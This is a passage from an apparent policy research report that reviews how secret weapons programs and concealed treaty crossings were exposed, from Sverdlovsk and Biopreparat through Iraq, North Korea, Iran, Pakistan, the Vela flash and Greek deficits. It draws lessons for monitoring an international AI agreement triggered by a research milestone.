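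Meselson finally led a team to the city in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the team returned in 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how they reconstructed the release. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so they used gravestones, autopsy notes, interviews with families and a list of victims that the Russian government had compiled to pay compensation.

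The team then mapped where 66 patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Fifty-seven had been in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip had attended military classes inside it that began on Monday, 2 April. Weather records from the local airport showed that the wind blew along the strip only on that Monday between the start of the classes and the first recorded illness on 4 April. Six villages where animals had died lay further along the same line. The researchers concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the military facility, and The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* quotes Meselson calling the findings "definitive proof".

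Proof that the anthrax came from Compound 19 did not establish that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Meselson estimated that less than a gram had escaped, which could have come from permitted defensive research. American weapons experts thought the release must have involved pounds. Testimony from inside the program strengthened the case that Compound 19 was making weapons. Alibek said that it produced anthrax on an industrial scale, and he told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system.

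The accident led the Soviet military to close the production plant at Sverdlovsk and move its work to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. Boris Yeltsin, the regional Communist Party chief in 1979, later said he had believed that the authorities had scrapped the production facilities for good.

### Two defectors and more denials

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, dates the defection to late October, while Zilinskas says March. Pasechnik's account of the program showed the British and American governments that they had badly underestimated its size.

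They kept the news quiet at first. When President George H. W. Bush met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989, he didn't mention biological weapons. The Berlin Wall had just fallen, and the two leaders had the future of Germany to discuss.

Internal documents that Hoffman obtained show how Soviet officials reacted. In December 1989 they decided to keep the tainted-meat story. In January the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans. The defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that an exchange would contradict all Soviet claims never to have had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry backed down the next day.

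The British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest on 14 May 1990. Alibek, then still at Biopreparat, brought the draft reply to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true," according to a book presentation by CISSM (2013), a research center at the University of Maryland. That August, the talking points that Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze took to a meeting with his American counterpart included the sentence "We have no biological weapons."

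Yazov's objection matters for AI treaties that would require regular declarations. Each false declaration makes the truth more embarrassing to admit, because the government must confess to the earlier lies as well as the original violation. A government that hid a crossing for a few months might therefore keep hiding it even after its original reasons had disappeared.

Western experts first visited Soviet facilities in January 1991. Their hosts denied everything, and the visitors left more suspicious. Soviet experts visited American sites, and afterwards the Soviet government accused the United States of continuing its own offensive work.

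Alibek defected to the United States in 1992 and provided much more detail, including evidence that Russia was continuing parts of the program. Yeltsin, then president of Russia, privately admitted the violation to Bush in February that year, banned offensive work by decree in April and publicly acknowledged the deception in May.

### From suspicion to consequences

The table counts the years from March 1975, when the treaty took effect.

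| Date | What happened | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1980 | Suspicion: press reports and intelligence point to an accident at Compound 19 | 5 |
| 1989 | Proof for two governments: Pasechnik describes the program | About 14 |
| May 1990 | Consequence: Britain and the United States protest privately | 15 |
| January 1991 | Consequence: first Western visits, which settle nothing | 16 |
| May 1992 | Public proof: Yeltsin acknowledges the deception | 17 |
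| September 1992 | Consequence: Russia promises access to its facilities | 17½ |
| 1996 | The talks on access end without a finding | 21 |

The Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention throughout the 1980s but couldn't prove it. Once Britain and the United States had better evidence, they responded mainly with diplomatic pressure. Gorbachev couldn't fully control the officials who ran the program, and Yeltsin's admission came only after the Soviet Union had dissolved. It's hard to say how much longer the denials would have lasted if the Soviet Union had survived.

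The September 1992 promise was part of the trilateral process, in which Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to exchange visits and confirm that the program had ended. The three governments arranged visits to civilian sites but never agreed on access to military ones. NTI also blames the process's failure on competing political priorities and doubts about Russian openness. Many of the military officials who had run the program went on to control Russian biodefense and the commission meant to oversee disarmament. In 2014, Leitenberg told Time that three Russian laboratories were still closed to outsiders. By then, Russia was again officially denying that the Soviet Union had ever had an offensive program.

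Even this exposure didn't produce a system of inspections. Negotiators met 24 times over seven years to design one. Samore, who coordinated the American position from the White House, recalls that the Pentagon worried about national security and false accusations, the Commerce Department wanted to protect companies' trade secrets, and China, Pakistan and Russia opposed nearly all on-site inspections. The talks collapsed in 2001, when the George W. Bush administration rejected a weakened plan, saying it wouldn't catch cheating. AI companies would have similar trade secrets to protect from inspectors.

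### How far the comparison with AI holds

Biological and AI research both have lawful uses that look much like the forbidden or restricted ones. A factory that makes vaccines can also make biological weapons, and Samore notes that distinguishing defensive from offensive research often depends on intent. The failed visits of 1991 suggest that inspectors at an AI laboratory would need to see internal records and question staff freely, because they would learn little from a tour of the buildings.

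Biological weapons work and AI research can also both leave few signs visible to satellites. The images of Sverdlovsk showed roadblocks and trucks only because there had been an accident to respond to. Data centers are easier to find than biological laboratories, but a developer could reach the milestone without building a new one. An AI accident could reveal that a milestone had been hidden, but nobody could count on one.

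In both cases, the people with the best evidence work inside the program. Pasechnik told the West more about Biopreparat than it had learned in the previous fourteen years. Employees of an American AI company can talk to journalists or leave for a competitor far more easily than a Soviet scientist could go abroad. But if Kokotajlo is right about staffing, an automated laboratory would have fewer potential defectors.

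The Biological Weapons Convention already banned Biopreparat's weapons work, so Pasechnik could show a violation just by describing that work. A defector from an AI laboratory would also have to show that the laboratory had reached the milestone that triggers the treaty's obligations. Reaching that milestone may therefore be easier to hide than the Soviet case suggests.

However, an AI agreement could include regular reporting and challenge inspections, which the Biological Weapons Convention never had. The Soviet program's long life is therefore poor evidence of how long a secret would last under a treaty with strong monitoring.

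Biological weapons were also unlikely to give the Soviet Union a decisive lead. Britain had given up its own program partly because it thought nuclear weapons made biological ones pointless, and some Soviet officers agreed. If automated research could put one country far ahead, that country would have more to gain from hiding that it had reached the milestone. But its rivals would have more reason to act quickly on the evidence and would be less likely to leave the subject off the agenda, as Bush did at Malta.

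The difference in timescale may matter most. If hiding a milestone for a few months is enough to defeat the purpose of a pause, it would help little if other states found out eventually.

In the simple model of hiding, other states expose a secret at a constant monthly rate h. About 175 months passed between the treaty's entry into force and Pasechnik's defection, if he left in October 1989. The best estimate of h is therefore 1/175, or about 0.006, which means a 7% chance of exposure in a year. But with only one case, the 95% confidence interval for h is about 0.00014 to 0.021, or a 0.2% to 22% chance a year. Counting the suspicions of early 1980 as exposure would raise the best estimate to about 18% a year.

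Biopreparat shows that a major power can sign a treaty it means to break, and that a secret program with tens of thousands of employees can stay hidden for years. One case isn't enough to reliably estimate how often states would secretly violate an AI treaty. We also know about Biopreparat only because people exposed it, and any program that nobody has discovered is missing from the record.

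## How were other secret weapons programs found, and how long did it take?

Biopreparat stayed secret for about fourteen years under a treaty with no inspectors. Countries have monitored nuclear and missile agreements more closely and have usually found violations sooner. The table below shows how many years passed from the start of the secret work (or of the obligation, if that came later) until another government or an inspector had good evidence. Many of the starting dates are approximate.

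| Program | Obligation | Secret activity | Years until exposure | What exposed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Declare all nuclear material and facilities (NPT) | Uranium enrichment and bomb design | About 9 (1982–1991) | Inspections after a lost war, guided by intelligence | Inspectors dismantled the program |
| North Korea, plutonium | Same | Plutonium taken from reactor fuel | Less than 1 (1992) | Inspectors' samples | A threat to leave the NPT, then a deal in 1994 |
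| North Korea, uranium | No enrichment (1992 agreement with South Korea) | Enrichment with Pakistani technology | About 5 (late 1990s–2002) | American intelligence, partly on purchases | Withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, nuclear test in 2006 |
| Iran, Natanz | Declare all nuclear material and facilities (NPT) | Centrifuge program | About 17 (1985–2002) | An exiled opposition group | Inspections, sanctions, a deal in 2015 |
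| Iran, Fordow | Same, plus UN demands to stop enriching | Second enrichment plant | About 3 (2006–2009) | Western intelligence | Inspections and more sanctions |
| Libya | Declare all nuclear material and facilities (NPT) | Centrifuges bought on the black market | About 8 (1995–2003) | Intelligence on the suppliers, a seized cargo | Libya gave up the program |
| Syria | Same | Reactor of North Korean design | About 6 (2001–2007) | Israeli intelligence | Israel bombed the reactor |
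| Soviet Union, Krasnoyarsk radar | Early-warning radars only on the country's edge, facing outward (1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty) | Radar deep inside Siberia | About 4 (1979–1983) | American satellites | Moscow admitted the breach in 1989 and dismantled the radar |
| Russia, 9M729 missile | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km (1987 INF Treaty) | Ground-launched cruise missile | About 5 (2008–2013) | American intelligence | The United States left the treaty in 2019 |

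### Iraq's secret work beside inspected buildings

In June 1981, Israel bombed a reactor at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research center. Iraq then began enriching uranium in secret, partly at Tuwaitha itself. IAEA inspectors kept visiting the center and always found the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared, but they didn't routinely look in the other buildings. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the inspection system of that period concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

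One of Iraq's methods for enriching uranium was electromagnetic isotope separation. A magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter atoms, which a bomb needs, curve more sharply, so they can be collected separately. The United States used this method in the 1940s and later dropped it as inefficient. Foreign analysts didn't expect anyone to revive it, so it was easier to hide.

Iraq might have been producing large amounts of bomb-grade uranium by the mid-1990s if it hadn't invaded Kuwait in 1990. After an American-led coalition defeated Iraq, the UN Security Council ordered it to open its nuclear program to inspectors, who arrived on 15 May 1991. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq first tried to hide the whole program by stripping equipment from two sites, Tuwaitha and Tarmiya.

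In June the inspectors asked to enter an army barracks that other governments had identified from satellite images, but Iraq obstructed them. The chief inspector had ordered that nothing leave the sites, but the Iraqis removed material, and the inspectors photographed it. The IAEA reported that the photographs supported a strong suspicion of secret enrichment, and by the end of the visit the team had concluded that Iraq was using electromagnetic separation. On 7 July, Iraq admitted to working on four enrichment methods but still denied that it had wanted a bomb.

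Iraq disclosed more after August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and a former head of Iraq's weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Iraqi officials then confirmed that their centrifuge work had taken place in Rashdiya, a suburb of Baghdad, as the IAEA had long believed, and not at Tuwaitha, as they had declared. They also described a crash program to extract uranium from reactor fuel and turn it into metal by April 1991. Air raids had stopped this work that January.

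The crash program complicates Acton's argument that states avoid cheating with declared material. Inspectors had been counting this fuel for years, but Iraq planned to take it and build a bomb before they could react. Inspections at declared sites may deter a government only while it cares about being caught.

In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews by an American government laboratory, a former inspector recalls that Iraq moved its used reactor fuel to a farm outside Tuwaitha during wartime bombing and that satellites missed the move. Inspectors learned where the fuel was by talking at length with an Iraqi official who had instructions not to reveal it.

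Samples also gave the inspectors evidence. Those from four places in and around Tuwaitha regularly contained uranium enriched to 93%, according to a United Nations report from late 1991. The uranium France had supplied couldn't explain these traces because it had a different mix of isotopes. By then, according to the United Nations, inspectors were also starting to destroy the enrichment magnets, and Iraq had given up 78 assemblies of unused Soviet reactor fuel.

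Iraq is a poor model of what inspectors can achieve in normal times, because the inspectors there had the backing of a victorious coalition and could demand access that no undefeated state would have granted. Even so, Iraq withheld some information about its weapons programs for four more years.

### The Additional Protocol

The discoveries in Iraq came at almost the same time as inspections in South Africa and North Korea, and PNNL's interviewees credit all three with changing how the IAEA works. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing inspection arrangements. A state that adopts it must report more, including uranium mining, factories that make centrifuge parts, and enrichment research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, such as dust swabs that may contain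 microscopic particles of uranium.

Under the older system, inspectors mainly checked whether a state's list of nuclear material was accurate, and the protocol helps them check whether it is also complete. Baker notes that inspectors still depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to find a secret site, but that the protocol makes it politically much easier to follow up on a tip.

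Baker finds no known major failure of inspections under the protocol. That is encouraging, but few states are known to have tried serious violations under it, and his record wouldn't include a violation that nobody noticed. The protocol can also prompt a state to confess. Knox and Squassoni (2021) include South Korea's unreported nuclear activities among the NPT's failures. South Korea disclosed some of them itself in 2004, months after its protocol took effect, telling the IAEA that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium four years earlier.

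A state can also stop applying the protocol, as Iran did in February 2021. That summer the IAEA was still asking Iran to explain uranium particles that inspectors had found at three undeclared sites. According to FDD's *The IAEA's Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2021), the agency proposed setting a date for a meeting, but Iran did not reply. Iran later demanded that the agency close its inquiry into one of the sites.

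By 2026, after Israel and the United States had attacked Iran's nuclear sites, the IAEA couldn't verify even the nuclear material Iran had declared. The IAEA (2026) warned that the longer this lasted, the greater the risk that it would be unable to rule out diversion to weapons.

### North Korea hid, bargained, hid again and left

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but didn't bring its inspection agreement into force until April 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium from reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained less than 100 grams.

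Inspectors checked this using samples from the plant. Plutonium slowly turns into another element, americium, so the amount of americium in a sample indicates how long ago someone separated the plutonium. The samples pointed to several rounds of separation between 1989 and 1991. American satellite images also showed two sites that seemed to contain waste from the undeclared work.

When the IAEA demanded access to those sites in February 1993, North Korea refused. In March it gave three months' notice of withdrawal from the NPT, but suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. After a crisis that nearly led to war, the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994, under which North Korea would freeze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and two new reactors.

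The freeze held under inspection and, as Douglas Shaw points out in his review of Narang's book, created a verified obstacle to making plutonium at Yongbyon, the main nuclear site. But North Korea pursued enriched uranium while the agreement was in force, and the United States was late meeting its own commitments.

American officials confronted North Korea about its uranium program in October 2002. They said North Korean officials had admitted to it, but North Korea denied this. It expelled the inspectors in December and announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT the next day. It claimed that it had to give only one more day of notice because it had given the rest in 1993. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

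Hiding and openly refusing can be stages of a single strategy. Secrecy let North Korea keep working while it collected fuel oil under the agreement. When the work was discovered, North Korea left, having already prepared a way to do so quickly. It's less clear whether its leaders planned this sequence from the beginning or improvised after each exposure. They blamed American hostility and broken promises for their decision to leave.

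North Korea's secret uranium program also shows the danger of monitoring only the sites an agreement names. Inspectors could see that the reactor was idle, but the freeze gave them no way to find a uranium plant elsewhere. Under a similar AI agreement, inspectors might check large data centers while the important work moved to unreported sites.

### Hiding behind the wording of a treaty

Several governments concealed violations by making them look like permitted activities. Of these cases, Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz is the closest to an AI milestone that starts treaty obligations, because Iran's duty to report the plant depended on how far construction had progressed.

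An exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. Under the rules Iran had accepted, it had to give the IAEA the design of a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. Natanz was still under construction and contained none, so Iran could argue that it had been free to build the plant in secret. Inspectors had to look elsewhere for a clear breach, and they found that Iran had imported uranium and used it to test centrifuges without reporting either.

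In 2003, Iran agreed to report any new plant as soon as it decided to build one. Four years later it said it was returning to the 180-day rule, but the IAEA said Iran could not do this on its own. By then Iran was preparing Fordow, the mountain plant near Qom. It told the IAEA about Fordow in September 2009, probably after realizing that the plant was no longer secret. A few days later, the American, British and French leaders announced that they knew about it.

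After the 2002 revelation, the IAEA investigated and reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024). Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) finds that Iran disobeyed most of the Council's demands from 2006 to 2010, which included suspending enrichment. Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections only in the 2015 deal, thirteen years after the exposure. The United States left that deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits as American sanctions grew heavier.

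American satellites spotted a huge Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and its location and direction suggested that it would track incoming missiles. The Soviet government insisted until 1989 that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed. The argument about its purpose lasted six years, even though nobody needed to discover anything more.

Russia hid the 9M729 missile by combining two kinds of lawful test. The INF Treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was for ships or aircraft, and it allowed mobile ground launchers for missiles with a range under 500 kilometers. According to Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, Russia first flew the missile a long way from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile a short way from a mobile one. Each flight looked legal to an observer who didn't know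 the missile was the same. The treaty's on-site inspections had ended in 2001, so American intelligence agencies had to work out for themselves that the two kinds of test involved the same missile. Russia has never admitted the violation and says the missile's range is less than 500 kilometers.

A developer near an AI milestone could split up its evidence in a similar way. One set of records might show AI systems writing nearly all the code, and another might show them choosing the experiments. Outsiders who saw only one set might conclude that the developer hadn't met the trigger condition.

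### How often hiders got the bomb

Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* is the main attempt to count such cases for nuclear weapons. He predicts a state's strategy from a series of questions. A state that faces no serious threat develops nuclear technology but goes no further, which he calls technical hedging. A threatened state that a great power has formally promised to protect, such as Japan, becomes an insurance hedger, ready to build a bomb if the protection fails. A threatened state without such a promise becomes a hard hedger if its politicians can't agree on whether to build a bomb, as happened in Sweden and Switzerland.

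States that decide to build a nuclear weapon sprint, find shelter or hide, depending on whether others can and will stop them. Narang defines hiding as concealing the pursuit of nuclear weapons in the expectation of "a violent fate if discovered". The Soviet biological weapons program wouldn't fit this definition, because Moscow hid it to avoid embarrassment and countermeasures and had little reason to fear an attack.

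MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* gives his totals. At least 29 countries made some effort toward nuclear weapons, 19 tried to build them and 10 succeeded:

| Strategy | States that got the bomb |
|---|---|
| Sprinting | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, India |
| Sheltered pursuit | Israel, Pakistan, North Korea |
| Hiding | South Africa |

If each country appears only once in his totals, nine of the 19 countries that tried to build a bomb failed, and all nine had hidden their programs.

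This doesn't prove that secrecy causes failure. Narang's hiders are by definition the states that others could stop, and they might have failed even sooner if they had worked openly. The categories may also depend partly on hindsight, because a state whose protector had turned against it might no longer count as sheltered. MIT reports that Narang's model correctly predicts more than 85% of the historical cases, but he developed it by studying those same cases. In a review, Tobias Switzer considers the model a useful rule of thumb but not a testable statistical model.

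Punishment may also matter less to leaders than to their countries. Narang says hiders often calculate that "they'll lose the program but not the regime". Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, lost his reactor in 2007 and stayed in power for another seventeen years.

### The programs that nobody found

South Africa shows how easily a count like Narang's could miss a secret program. American officials suspected the country of working on a bomb, and its foreign minister, Pik Botha, told them in 1981 that it had growing nuclear "capacities", but they had little concrete information. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, then joined the NPT in 1991 and said nothing about them for nearly two more years. The world learned of the bombs in 1993 because the government announced them. If it had stayed silent, Narang might have counted nine programs and no successes.

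Other governments may have begun secret programs and quietly dropped them. Adding those to the record would lower the success rate of secret programs, while adding an undiscovered bomb would raise it. Either kind of case would show that secrets last longer than the known cases suggest.

A secret program can also come to light because it, or the government behind it, has failed. Inspectors could search Iraq only because it had lost a war. Libya had spent years on centrifuges without getting close to a bomb when it began secret talks with Britain and the United States in 2003, so it had little to lose by giving up the program. A more successful Libyan program might have stayed hidden longer. Such cases do not show that monitoring exposed the programs.

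The nine activities in the first table stayed secret for about 57 years in total, which suggests roughly a 15% chance of exposure each year. This estimate leaves out programs that were never discovered. If there were three, each lasting ten years, the chance would fall to about 10%. Even 15% a year is only about 1.3% a month, far below the 10% a month at which hiding stopped being worthwhile in the earlier model's invented example.

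### What gave warning in time

Intelligence agencies contributed to nearly every discovery, but they rarely relied on satellites alone. Satellites worked best at Krasnoyarsk, where the forbidden radar was enormous and stood in the open. Syria disguised its reactor building, and Israel became confident about what it contained only after Israeli agents obtained photographs of the interior.

Purchasing records were most useful when a program depended on foreign suppliers. American and British agencies had penetrated the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. In October 2003 they arranged for a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya to be diverted and searched. Libya publicly gave up its program two months later, though it had already been negotiating.

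Defectors and dissidents could explain what a site was for, which outsiders often couldn't work out from images. Environmental samples gave strong proof, but someone first had to know where to look and get inside. IAEA inspectors reached the Syrian site in June 2008, nine months after the bombing, and found uranium particles even though Syria had cleared the wreckage and put up a new building. The Soviet biological program was the only one in which an accident, the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, supplied the first strong clue.

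Whether the warning came in time depended on how close the program was to finishing and on what other countries were willing to do. The United States discovered the Krasnoyarsk radar before it was working, and it never went into service. Israel destroyed the Syrian reactor when, by Narang's estimate, Assad was within weeks of completing it. Iraq's enrichment program came to light only after the Gulf War had stopped it. Russia deployed the 9M729 despite years of American complaints. North Korea's neighbors had fourteen years between the first suspicious samples and the first nuclear test but didn't prevent the test.

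These programs needed years to produce a weapon, so other countries could discover one after five years and still have time to act. But a six-month delay in discovering a hidden AI milestone could defeat a pause. Only one case in the table, North Korea's plutonium, was exposed in under a year. Inspectors were already at the site and could work out from the material when the undeclared work had taken place.

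## What have governments and companies done when crossing a line would bring obligations?

Most of the secret nuclear and missile programs on record broke rules that already applied. Under a treaty triggered by an AI milestone, the burdensome duties begin only after someone establishes that a developer has reached it. Governments have faced comparable rules in foreign aid, nuclear testing, public finance and public health, and some AI companies have written similar rules for themselves.

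| Case | The line | What crossing it would bring | Who decided | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressler Amendment, 1985–1990 | Pakistan possesses a nuclear explosive device | An end to most American aid and arms sales | The US president, every year | Presidents certified that Pakistan had no device, until Bush stopped in 1990 |
| Vela flash, 1979 | A country tests a nuclear weapon | American sanctions | The US government | Expert panels disagreed, and the government never announced that a test had occurred |
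| Greek deficits, 2009 | A budget deficit above 3% of GDP | EU demands to cut the deficit, and possible fines | EU finance ministers, relying on Greek figures | Greece misreported its figures, and a new government corrected them |
| SARS, 2002–2003 | An outbreak of a disease on an international list | A duty to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) | The Chinese government | SARS wasn't on the list, and officials concealed the outbreak |

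Greek and Chinese officials held back evidence about their own countries, as a state would if it were hiding an AI research milestone. In the two American cases, the US government had evidence about another country but strong reasons not to reach a conclusion. Even if monitors detected every crossing, an AI agreement could fail because governments had similar reasons not to conclude that a line had been crossed.

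### Pakistan's yearly certificate

In 1976, Congress passed the Symington Amendment, which barred aid to countries outside the NPT that began enriching uranium for weapons. President Carter used it to suspend aid to Pakistan in 1979 after the United States discovered an enrichment plant at Kahuta. That December, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main channel for American support to the Afghan resistance. The Reagan administration then got Congress to waive the law for five years, according to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013), a collection of declassified documents.

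The Pressler Amendment of August 1985 set new conditions for continuing military aid to Pakistan. The president had to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* calls the first certification factual and the second a matter of judgment.

The State Department already knew in 1983 that Pakistan had an active weapons project, according to a declassified memo reported by the Los Angeles Times (1992). In August 1987, a senior American diplomat, Michael Armacost, told Pakistan's ruler, General Zia, that the United States had information about enrichment above 90% at Kahuta, a level suitable for a bomb. Zia had promised Reagan that enrichment would stay below 5%. He laughed off the charge and said the Americans would have to accept his word. In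 1986, Pakistani officials had told a visiting congressman that independent checks would intrude on their sovereignty.

A month before Armacost's visit, American agents had arrested Arshed Pervez, who was trying to buy a special steel used in centrifuges. The case could trigger another law, the Solarz Amendment, which cut off aid to countries that illegally sought nuclear weapons material in the United States. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the government's arms control agency, wanted Reagan to invoke that law and delay the yearly Pressler certification to pressure Pakistan. But the State Department worried that this would weaken the American position in talks with the Soviets on Afghanistan. On 17 December 1987, the day a jury convicted Pervez, Reagan certified that Pakistan had no nuclear device. The following month he invoked the Solarz Amendment and immediately waived it on national security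 grounds.

President Bush certified again in October 1989. His one-sentence *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act* (1989) gives no evidence for either claim. A year later he stopped certifying, and Pakistan couldn't collect 28 F-16 fighter aircraft it had ordered, as Senator Larry Pressler recalled in the Congressional Record (1995). Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February 1989, so the United States needed Pakistan less. Pakistan's nuclear program had also had more time to advance, so it is hard to say how much of the change was political.

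It's also disputed whether the earlier certifications were false. The Los Angeles Times described the continuing aid as an apparent violation of the law. But a country can have a weapons project for years before it has a weapon, and the Pressler Amendment covered only possession. Dawn argues that the amendment's wording, read closely, favored continued aid. Pressler himself came to think that the draft by Senator Alan Cranston that his own text replaced would have ended aid sooner, according to an extract from his memoir published by Penguin India.

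Reagan administration officials had a reason not to learn too much about Pakistan's nuclear program. Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* describes a fear inside the administration that Pakistan might tell it the "truth" about its nuclear activities, which would make certification impossible. Members of an AI treaty could have the same fear if they had to punish any state that crossed the trigger, and they might avoid asking an ally questions that could reveal it had done so.

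Representative James Leach saw a related problem with the Solarz Amendment in 1987, arguing that it put the administration "so much on the spot" that a waiver was almost inevitable. He suggested a partial cut in aid instead. His point is a good argument against making the consequences of a determination too severe, because a smaller penalty that a government is willing to impose may deter more than a large one that it will find a way around.

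The duty in this case fell on the United States, which had to give up a useful relationship if it found that Pakistan had crossed the line. Parties to an AI treaty could face a similar choice if one crossing made every party pause, because agreeing that the leader had crossed would oblige the others to halt their own laboratories. A state far behind might be glad to halt, while a state close to its own crossing might prefer to leave the question open.

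### The flash that nobody had to explain

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces a distinctive double flash of light. On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite, built to watch for such flashes, recorded one somewhere around the South Atlantic. President Carter wrote in his diary that it was either South Africa, "Israel using a ship at sea, or nothing".

A confirmed test would have forced difficult decisions on Carter. Burr and Cohen (2016) explain in *The Vela Incident* that sanctions on Israel would have been a political catastrophe and could have undone the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, which Carter had helped negotiate that spring. A finding against South Africa could have disrupted talks about its nuclear program and about the future of Rhodesia and Namibia. In Fairewinds' *Flash from the past*, Leonard Weiss, who then worked on nonproliferation for a senator,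 adds that if the government had announced a test without being able to name the culprit, people would have concluded that the United States couldn't properly monitor the treaty banning tests in the atmosphere.

Some officials thought that doing nothing also carried risks. Gerard Smith, Carter's special representative on nonproliferation, warned that inaction could make it harder to restrain Pakistan and India. In October, he believed that the intelligence agencies had high confidence that a nuclear explosion had occurred.

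The CIA had asked three experienced scientists to look at the data that month. They concluded that the signals were consistent with a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, though the satellite's two light sensors had recorded different brightness levels for the second flash. One of them, the weapons designer Richard Garwin, said he would bet 2 to 1 on an explosion. He also suggested that a larger group of skeptical experts check whether natural events could have produced the same readings.

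The story leaked to the press on 25 October. Around the same time, Carter's science adviser appointed a panel of eight scientists under Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer at MIT, to examine the technical evidence, including possible natural causes and false alarms. The panel reported in the spring of 1980 that the signal was probably not from a nuclear event. A small meteoroid might have hit the satellite, or sunlight might have reflected off a passing piece of debris. Garwin joined the panel and signed its report, and Burr and Cohen say nobody knows exactly why he changed his mind.

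The panel had good reason for doubt. Air samples collected by aircraft had shown no radioactive fallout, and seismic records contained nothing useful. New Zealand scientists thought they had found fallout in rainwater, but they were mistaken. The satellite was also more than two years past its design lifetime.

But many government scientists and intelligence analysts rejected the conclusion, according to a National Security Archive (2006) document collection. The US Naval Research Laboratory traced underwater sound recorded that day to the area of South Africa's Prince Edward Islands. Jack Varona of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that the signals were unique to nuclear explosions at sea and called the panel's report a "whitewash, due to political considerations". In February 1980, Carter wrote of a "growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had conducted a test. His national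 security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, expressed a similar view in 2016, according to the Wilson Center's *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery*.

Burr and Cohen favor the view that the satellite detected a nuclear test, most likely by Israel and possibly with South African help. Neither country's officials have confirmed this. Experts assembled by Foreign Policy magazine reviewed the evidence on the fortieth anniversary, but Ynetnews' *Carter administration covered up clandestine Israeli nuclear test* (2019) notes that there was still no conclusive evidence connecting Israel to the flash.

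The later evidence makes a test more likely than not, but it doesn't prove that Ruina's panel was dishonest. Garwin had proposed a skeptical review before the story leaked, for sound scientific reasons. The documents show that officials knew how much trouble a positive finding would cause, so they would have been relieved by a meteoroid explanation even if it was wrong.

Much depended on how sure the government had to be. Garwin initially put the chance that there had been no explosion at one in three. A paper that October by Lewis Macfarlane, a State Department official, implied that even a 15% to 30% chance of a technical malfunction would make a big difference to the American response. Representative Stephen Solarz, by contrast, argued that his amendment obliged a president to act on a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that a violation was more likely than not. Garwin's initial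 estimate would have met that standard. If an AI treaty didn't specify how much proof its expert panel needed, its members could keep asking for more.

### Greece's deficit figures

Countries that use the euro are supposed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. If a country exceeds this limit, the EU's finance ministers can decide that it has an excessive deficit, set a deadline for correcting it and eventually impose fines. The ministers rely on figures that the country's own statisticians send to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office.

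In October 2009, a newly elected Greek government raised the forecast for that year's deficit from 3.7% of GDP to 12.5%. Eurostat seriously doubted the Greek figures and published a formal reservation on 21 October, according to the Council of the European Union (2010). In January 2010, the European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) accused the Greek authorities of "deliberate misreporting", as quoted in EUobserver's *EU report slams Greece over false statistics* (2010).

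The deliberate misreporting was probably much smaller than the total revision. Neos Kosmos lists five categories that the Commission said Greece had deliberately misreported, including hospital debts and EU grants. Each involved hundreds of millions of euros, so together they came to less than €5 billion. The revision from 3.7% to 12.5% of GDP came to about €21 billion in an economy of roughly €240 billion. The Council's account suggests that overspending and weak revenue explain much of the rest. The government's wage bill alone exceeded its target by 0.7% of GDP, and Greece had only partly carried out the savings it announced in June.

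The old forecast of 3.7% was already above the 3% limit, so in 2009 Greece was hiding how far its deficit exceeded the limit. A decade earlier, it had hidden that it was over the limit at all. A 2004 audit found that its deficit had been above the limit in 1999, the year used to judge whether it could adopt the euro.

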